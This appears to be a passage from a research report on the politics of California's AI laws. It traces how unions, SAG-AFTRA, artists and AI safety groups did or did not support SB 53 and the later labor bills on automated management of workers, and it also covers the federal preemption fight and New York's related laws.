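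It is unclear who asked for the change. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not remember the details, and his staff would not say who had taken part. His office acknowledged talks with the trade group TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. Anthropic had objected to whistleblower protection for contractors in 2024, but there is no evidence that the company asked Wiener to remove it in 2025. After the amendments, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and a third trade group still complained that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry.

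Encode, the youth-led group formerly called Encode Justice, again sponsored Wiener's bill and defended the narrower wording. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, told the Public Press that AI companies worried about insiders revealing trade secrets, and that Encode was "trying to find the balance" between those worries and public safety. An AI safety group was thus defending a limit on workers' rights that a union would normally resist, yet no union appears to have objected publicly. The complaints came from the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local group that monitors surveillance and government transparency.

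Labor did keep its place in CalCompute. Unions will have three of the 14 seats on the consortium that plans the cluster, and the consortium must recommend how CalCompute can give priority to the existing public workforce. As in SB 1047, none of this happens unless the legislature funds it.

### The unions that came back

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) published the last official list of SB 53's supporters before the final votes. Its staff verified 48 names on 9 September, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the District Council of Iron Workers. The Assembly committee listed the same three for its hearing two days later. SAG-AFTRA and UFCW are on neither list. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also mentions SEIU in a short summary of who supported the bill.

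The Federation's support for SB 53 is much better documented than its support for SB 1047 in 2024, for which the only evidence was a press release from that bill's sponsors. On 7 August 2025, Ivan Fernandez signed a joint letter on the Federation's behalf to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides whether bills are worth their cost to the state. Keith Dunn signed for the Iron Workers, but SEIU did not sign. The copy that Encode (2025) published has 34 signatures, most from AI safety groups, researchers and small technology companies.

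The signers argued that the benefits of "avoiding catastrophic harm" greatly outweighed the bill's cost. They cited the experts' warnings about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but did not mention jobs, wages or digital replicas. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA was the only union to make this kind of argument in public. Joining someone else's letter takes little effort, and the sponsors probably wrote the text. But the Federation and the Iron Workers had now signed a letter that argued for regulating AI because it might cause a catastrophe, which the record does not show either of them doing in 2024.

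The same actors and unions eventually supported SB 53, but they were slow to do so. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters in April 2025 included no unions, even though the bill then consisted entirely of its two most labor-friendly parts. By the same point in 2024, the Iron Workers had officially supported SB 1047.

| Supporter | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers | Committee lists from April | August letter; both September lists |
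| SEIU California | Committee lists from June | Both September lists |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Sponsors' press release | August letter; both September lists |
| UFCW | Sponsors' press release | No record |
| SAG-AFTRA | Post on X; letter to Newsom | No record |
| Artists | Open letter with more than 125 signers | Unnamed "celebrities" in a press release |

This evidence doesn't prove that the three labor organizations approved of the bill Newsom signed. The August letter supported the July version, which still included audits starting in 2030. The Assembly committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to change their positions after the September amendments, and the lists support that warning. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy appear as supporters on both lists, though both regretted the final whistleblower section. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8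 September but was missing from the list that Senate staff verified the next day. Encode appears on the Assembly's list three times under slightly different names.

The lists are even less informative about support that arrived after the legislature had finished. SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her wrote to Newsom at that stage in 2024. None of them is on the 2025 lists, but any of them could have written to him again without appearing there. SAG-AFTRA might also have left the matter to the Federation, which speaks for AFL-CIO unions in Sacramento. But the union had publicized its support for SB 1047, and no similar statement about SB 53 has come to light.

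### The missing celebrities

On 24 September 2025, exactly a year after the artists published their letter, 23 organizations wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53 (Encode 2025). They were mainly youth groups, parents' groups and critics of the technology industry, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and Common Sense Media. No union or artists' group signed the letter. Encode was one of the main organizers, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

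The signers wrote that policymakers had failed to see the dangers of social media fifteen years earlier, and that the same companies were now leading the race to build advanced AI. They argued that whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed internal research at Facebook, could have come forward years sooner with better protection. They did not mention that the legislature had just narrowed SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. Parents and young people were now arguing from their own experience, as SAG-AFTRA had in 2024.

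One source, the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader in AI* (2025), lists "celebrities" among the bill's backers, along with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, but gives no names. The group's affiliate, Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. Its statement, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), thanks Wiener, the other sponsors and a "broad coalition of allies" but does not mention celebrities. When Wiener's office collected praise for the bill in September, it quoted eight people, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several company founders, but no performers or union officials.

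The celebrities may have posted about SB 53 or contacted Newsom privately. The phrase could also be left over from the SB 1047 campaign. It includes no names, so it is weak evidence that Hollywood took part.

Sean Astin would have been an obvious person to speak up for SB 53, the direct successor to SB 1047, because he had written his own letter to Newsom supporting the earlier bill. By October 2025 he was president of SAG-AFTRA. That month he and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, publicly thanked the governor for signing a different AI-related law, SB 683, which protects performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*.

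### Possible reasons for the silence

SB 53 had less need of celebrity support because it faced less opposition. The Senate's list of opponents had eight names, compared with more than 150 for SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 1047 had contained a good idea but that its testing requirements would have been "too rigid" for such a fast-moving field. After the signing, even Meta called the new law "a positive step". The artists' appeals in 2024 had presented the fight as one between ordinary people and Silicon Valley's billionaires, and that argument was harder to make for a bill with support inside the industry.

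Some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a late campaign against SB 53, according to Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate gave it final approval 29 to 8 the next day. The Assembly margin was wider than SB 1047's, while the Senate vote was almost the same.

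Newsom's attitude probably made more difference. He seemed to be leaning toward a veto when the artists wrote to him about SB 1047, whereas SB 53 drew on a report he had commissioned. The Hill reported that he hinted at his support in the week before he signed. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from his office, presented the law as both a boost to innovation and a safety measure, so he evidently saw little conflict between the two.

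Newsom also signed SB 53 quickly, just 16 days after the Senate's final vote. In 2024, the artists published their letter 26 days after the final vote on SB 1047. If they had waited that long again, SB 53 would already have been law. This explains the artists' silence better than SAG-AFTRA's, because the union took only 12 days to call for support of SB 1047.

SB 53's weaker provisions are a less convincing explanation for SAG-AFTRA's silence. The bill still dealt with biological weapons and cyberattacks, the two dangers the union had named in its letter to Newsom. The union had also called SB 1047 only a first step, so it could have accepted a weaker bill. Its silence is slight evidence against the idea that its leaders had adopted catastrophic risk as a lasting cause, though it would be stronger evidence if the bill had been in danger of failing.

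The unions were also working on other AI bills. SAG-AFTRA (2025) was a sponsor of AB 412, on the use of copyrighted work to train AI. The Federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez (2025), wrote to Newsom on 3 October in favor of SB 7, which called for human review when employers use automated systems to discipline or fire workers. This did not stop the Federation from supporting SB 53, and in 2024 SAG-AFTRA had endorsed SB 1047 while two of its own bills awaited Newsom's signature.

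Some public attention had moved to chatbots that act as companions for children. By 22 September, nearly 70 organizations and a number of prominent people were asking Newsom to sign AB 1064, a bill to restrict such products, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had campaigned for SB 1047 before and after the veto, criticized Newsom over the children's bill in October 2025. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared' to Sign AI Regulation* quotes him as saying that, as the father of an eight-year-old, he was "livid" about children's "synthetic intimacy" with chatbots.

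The campaign's organizers had changed as well. The Center for AI Safety had handled publicity for some of the artists in 2024, and its Action Fund had sponsored SB 1047. The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53 and is not on either list of supporters. The Secure AI Project replaced it as a sponsor, alongside Encode and Economic Security California Action. Dean Ball credited Encode with recruiting performers in 2024, but in September 2025 it was gathering signatures from parents' and youth groups. The performers may have stayed quiet partly because nobody asked them to support the bill.

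## Have unions, artists and AI safety groups worked together on other AI laws?

On 3 October 2025, four days after Newsom signed SB 53, the California Federation of Labor Unions and 36 other organizations sent him a letter asking him to sign SB 7, a labor bill about employers' use of software to manage workers. The Federation had just supported SB 53, the AI safety groups' bill, but *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation's online copy of the letter, lists none of those groups as signers.

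### The first "robot bosses" bill

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Stockton, wrote SB 7, and the Federation sponsored it. The bill dealt with "automated decision systems", which turn data into scores, classifications or recommendations that assist or replace a manager's decisions. In the letter to Newsom, supporters described drivers for Amazon Flex, an app-based delivery service, who said they had lost their jobs because of road work, traffic jams or locked apartment complexes. Nurses who found shifts through apps had lost access to the apps for missing work, even when they were sick or their cars had broken down.

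According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), employers would have had to give workers at least 30 days' notice before using an automated decision system for decisions about pay, schedules, promotion and similar matters. They could not have disciplined or fired anyone based solely on a system's output. If they relied mainly on the output, a human reviewer would have had to check it and consider other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The same rule would have applied to deactivating a contractor's account, the gig economy's equivalent of firing. Employers could not have based a decision only or mainly on customer ratings. Violations would have carried a $500 penalty.

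The Assembly had already amended SB 7 to remove workers' rights to appeal a decision, correct errors in their data and sue their employer. The bill then passed the Assembly 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9. Senator Scott Wiener voted for it.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October, for reasons much like those he had given for vetoing SB 1047. He shared the concern about harm to workers but called the notice requirements "unfocused" because they would apply to businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought customer ratings could be a good way to reward high-performing employees, and he wanted to see how well new rules from the state's privacy agency worked before adding a law.

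### The unions' warning in February 2026

On 4 February 2026, union leaders from California, Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina responded to the veto at a press conference in Sacramento. They told Newsom, whom many people expected to run for president in 2028, that he would need to be tougher on the technology industry if he wanted their support. Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reported that they also brought up his close ties to Silicon Valley.

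In The Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026), Lorena Gonzalez, the Federation's president, doubted that union members would want to "walk precincts", or canvass door to door, for a candidate who ignored what was "taking away their jobs". She also warned that Newsom would face questions about "Big Tech billionaires that are trying to buy our government", according to the California State Senate's *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers*. Mark Ruffalo and other artists had used similar language about SB 1047.

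The unions also borrowed terms from the AI safety groups but used them differently. In *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*, the AFL-CIO, the national labor federation, called for state-level "AI Safety Guardrails" and warned of the "existential risks that AI poses to workers". It then described lost or worse jobs, threats to workplace safety and privacy, and violations of labor and civil rights. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, uses "existential risk" to mean the end of humanity. A union that campaigns for "AI safety" has therefore not necessarily joined the campaign behind SB 1047.

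No union is known to have made a similar threat over SB 1047 or SB 53. Labor used its strongest leverage over Newsom, the prospect of withholding campaign help, for its own bills.

### The laws of 30 September 2026

The unions won most of what they wanted. Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on labor's list, Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Five of the bills he signed on 30 September, his last day to act on that year's legislation, appear in a statement by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026):

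| Law | Sponsors | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | The Federation and the Teamsters | An employer may not discipline or fire an employee solely on the output of an automated system. If the employer relies mainly on one, a person must corroborate the decision. |
| SB 951 | The Federation | When AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause of a mass layoff, relocation or closure, the employer must add information about it to the notice that state law already requires. |
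| AB 1883 | The Federation and the Teamsters | Employers may not use AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. |
| AB 1331 | The Federation and the Teamsters | Employers generally may not use surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. |
| AB 1979 | The California Nurses Association | Licensed health professionals, rather than AI, must make the decisions about patient care. |

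Earlier in September, he had signed other union-backed bills. One stops the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, another requires public school employees to be human, and a third gives customers the right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes of asking.

SB 947 was McNerney's second attempt at SB 7. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) called it "significantly narrower" in June, because McNerney had dropped the advance notices and the limit on customer ratings, both of which Newsom had objected to. Business groups complained that the bill undid many of the compromises in SB 7. Both descriptions had some basis. An early version of SB 947 brought back workers' right to sue and a ban on using predictions of their behavior, and the June version still barred employers from acting on a system's output that nobody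 could corroborate.

By September, the right to sue was gone again, along with protection for contractors. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Employees will be able to ask for a description of the data the system used about them, but not a copy. The state Labor Commissioner may choose to enforce the law, and public prosecutors can also sue. Each violation costs the employer $500. Unions can waive the law in a contract that protects workers from management by algorithm. "It should be a stronger bill," Gonzalez said in Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an earlier version of Johnson's story.

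The legislature cut SB 951 even further. The May version would have required 60 days' notice whenever AI eliminated the jobs of 25 or more workers within 30 days, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 951* (2026). Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. At companies with more than 100 workers, people who lost their jobs would have had the first chance at other openings. The final law adds information to existing notices instead of creating a new one. For mass layoffs, those notices are required when an employer of at least 75 people lays off 50 or more within 30 days. A company that replaces 30 clerks with AI would have had to give notice under the May version, but not under the final law unless it is also closing or moving the workplace. The Federation said the law also directs the state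 to study AI's effect on hiring.

The two bills Newsom vetoed would have protected health care workers. One would have banned replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other would have barred retaliation against staff who refused to follow an AI system's recommendation.

The February threat probably helped, since Newsom signed a version of a bill he had rejected the year before. But McNerney had also removed much of what Newsom disliked, so the threat may not have been decisive. An AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

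### Who supported labor's bills

If the unions had backed SB 1047 or SB 53 in exchange for help, the AI safety groups should have supported the unions' bills. The official lists and the SB 7 letter do not show them doing so:

| Document | Supporters | Unions that had backed SB 1047 | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7, letter of 3 October 2025 | 37 | The Federation, SEIU and UFCW | None |
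| SB 7, official list of 16 October 2025 | 55 | The Federation, SEIU and UFCW | None |
| SB 947, Senate list of 14 May 2026 | 31 | The Federation | None |
| SB 951, Senate list of 14 May 2026 | 26 | The Federation and SEIU | None |

Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund are missing from all four. Economic Security California Action is also missing, although it has called for protecting workers from algorithms.

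These lists have the same weaknesses as the ones for Wiener's bills. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) omits the Teamsters, although the Federation names them as a co-sponsor. The Assembly committee's June list omits the Federation, although the staff quoted its letter on the previous page. A group missing from one list may well have supported the bill. It is less likely that all four organizations campaigned for labor's bills without appearing in any of these documents, especially the letter, which the signers chose to join.

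The evidence therefore suggests that unions and AI safety groups did not trade support, at least on these bills. The Federation signed a joint letter for SB 53 in August 2025 and asked for signatures on SB 7 less than two months later, when any agreement to trade support should still have been fresh. AI safety groups may have helped labor on other bills or in private. Their absence from the SB 7 campaign does not necessarily mean they opposed the bill, since they have small staffs and many employers' groups fought it.

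Labor's allies outside the unions were mostly groups concerned with privacy, civil liberties and corporate power. TechEquity, which supported SB 1047, also backed SB 7, SB 947 and SB 951. So did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had wanted amendments to SB 1047. Oakland Privacy supported both SB 53 and SB 947. People who distrust technology companies were therefore a more lasting link between AI safety bills and labor bills than people who fear dangerous models.

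The two campaigns had some of the same opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 1047, SB 7 and SB 947. Contractors lost protection first in SB 53 and then in SB 947, but the campaigns did not unite over this because Encode had accepted the cut to SB 53.

There was more overlap among the legislators. Wiener voted for SB 7 and supported SB 947 and SB 951 in committee. In 2026, McNerney also wrote a bill to have the state approve and regulate independent organizations that assess the risks of large AI models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written the replica law for dead performers, proposed a registry of AI auditors. According to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026), these two bills set up a voluntary system of outside review. Lost Coast Outpost reported that Newsom signed "a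 pair of bills that foster more monitoring of AI models", apparently these two. The bills brought back, in voluntary form, something like the audits the legislature had cut from SB 53.

In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Governor Newsom also announced the labor laws alongside new protections for people's likenesses and AB 1864, which requires companies that supply synthetic genetic material to verify their customers and check what they are sending. AB 1864 addresses part of the biological danger that SAG-AFTRA named in its letter about SB 1047. But the joint announcement does not mean that the laws' supporters campaigned together.

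### SAG-AFTRA's own bills

SAG-AFTRA is not on the lists for SB 7, SB 947 or SB 951, and it did not sign the SB 7 letter. Other Hollywood unions did sign, including the California council of the crews' union IATSE and the International Cinematographers Guild. In 2024, by contrast, SAG-AFTRA campaigned for SB 1047 while IATSE took no known position. Johnson names SAG-AFTRA among the unions that co-sponsored bills on labor's 2026 list, so it did take part in labor's wider campaign.

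After the veto of SB 1047, the union continued to work mainly on likenesses, voices and creative work. It helped draft SB 683, which lets a court order someone to take down an unauthorized replica while a lawsuit is under way. Otherwise, a fake advertisement could stay online for months before the performer won the case. Newsom signed the bill on Friday 10 October 2025. The following Monday, TheWrap reported, Sean Astin said the law showed that "California stands with performers against A.I. abuse". Newsom vetoed the Federation's SB 7 that Monday. SAG-AFTRA and the rest of the labor movement were dealing with the governor on separate bills, so he could support one group's bill and reject the other's.

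The union's copyright bill, AB 412, also divided groups that were on the same side elsewhere. Bauer-Kahan's bill would require developers to disclose when they train generative AI on copyrighted material. SAG-AFTRA co-sponsored it with the National Association of Voice Actors and the Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors, according to KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento*. At a hearing in March 2025, Bauer-Kahan said the bill "merely provides the copyright holder with notice" and left the courts to decide whether the training was legal.

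The Electronic Frontier Foundation, labor's ally on SB 7, opposed AB 412 alongside the California Chamber of Commerce. The foundation's representative called the bill "an impossible new regulatory regime" and warned that it could help the largest companies, which can afford licenses and lawyers.

Joely Fisher told KQED that SAG-AFTRA kept returning to the legislature because the AI terms in its 2023 contract had come together only at the last minute, and the union had always known it would need laws to enforce some of them. She was now less worried about copies of particular actors than about a character that is "a little bit of all of us", which a developer could make by blending many performers' work. A law like AB 2602, which covers contracts for a specific person's replica, offers little protection against such a character.

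A 2026 California law requires advertisers to disclose when they use AI-generated actors, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*, which described the bill as backed by SAG-AFTRA. Disclosure alone does not stop an advertiser from hiring fewer actors.

In Washington, SAG-AFTRA's priority was the NO FAKES Act, a bill against deepfakes. By 16 June 2026, more than 16,000 people had signed the union's open letter asking Congress to pass it, Fuster (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. A Senate committee was due to discuss the bill that week. "Unchecked AI can ruin lives," said Astin, the union's president. He had written his own letter supporting SB 1047 in 2024, but he was now campaigning for the union on an issue that directly affected its members.

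When it was published, the artists' letter for SB 1047 had less than 1% as many signers as the NO FAKES letter. The numbers are not a fair measure of how much performers cared about each bill, because the NO FAKES letter was an online petition that SAG-AFTRA promoted to its members, while the SB 1047 letter was signed by well-known people in the last days before a deadline. Still, SAG-AFTRA ran a mass campaign for the bill on its members' likenesses and had not run one for the bill on AI catastrophes.

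### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Unions, artists and AI safety groups all had something to lose, because the ban could have threatened California's replica laws and future laws on workplace software or frontier models.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that includes SAG-AFTRA, wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose the ban on state AI laws. According to The Trichordist's *@human_artistry Campaign Letter Opposing AI Safe Harbor Moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill*, the ban would endanger state laws against deepfakes and proposals to reduce bias in AI, and would keep states from making developers disclose their training material. Artists need that information to prove that a company has used their work.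 The letter mentions "public safety" but not biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

Encode, an AI safety group, also campaigned against the ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed in July by 99 votes to 1. Artists and Encode wanted the same result for different reasons, and each could defend the states' right to pass the laws it favored without supporting the other's. State officials from both parties also opposed the ban, so this is weak evidence of a special alliance between artists and AI safety groups.

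### New York's laws and the statement on superintelligence

Unions and AI safety groups also ran parallel campaigns in New York. SAG-AFTRA supported a law on synthetic performers in advertisements, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Encode supported the RAISE Act, which she signed later that month. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents.

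Some individual artists supported stricter limits on AI than the unions did. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had campaigned for SB 1047 a year earlier, signed the statement. The proposed ban was much stricter than SB 1047, which would not have banned the development of more powerful models.
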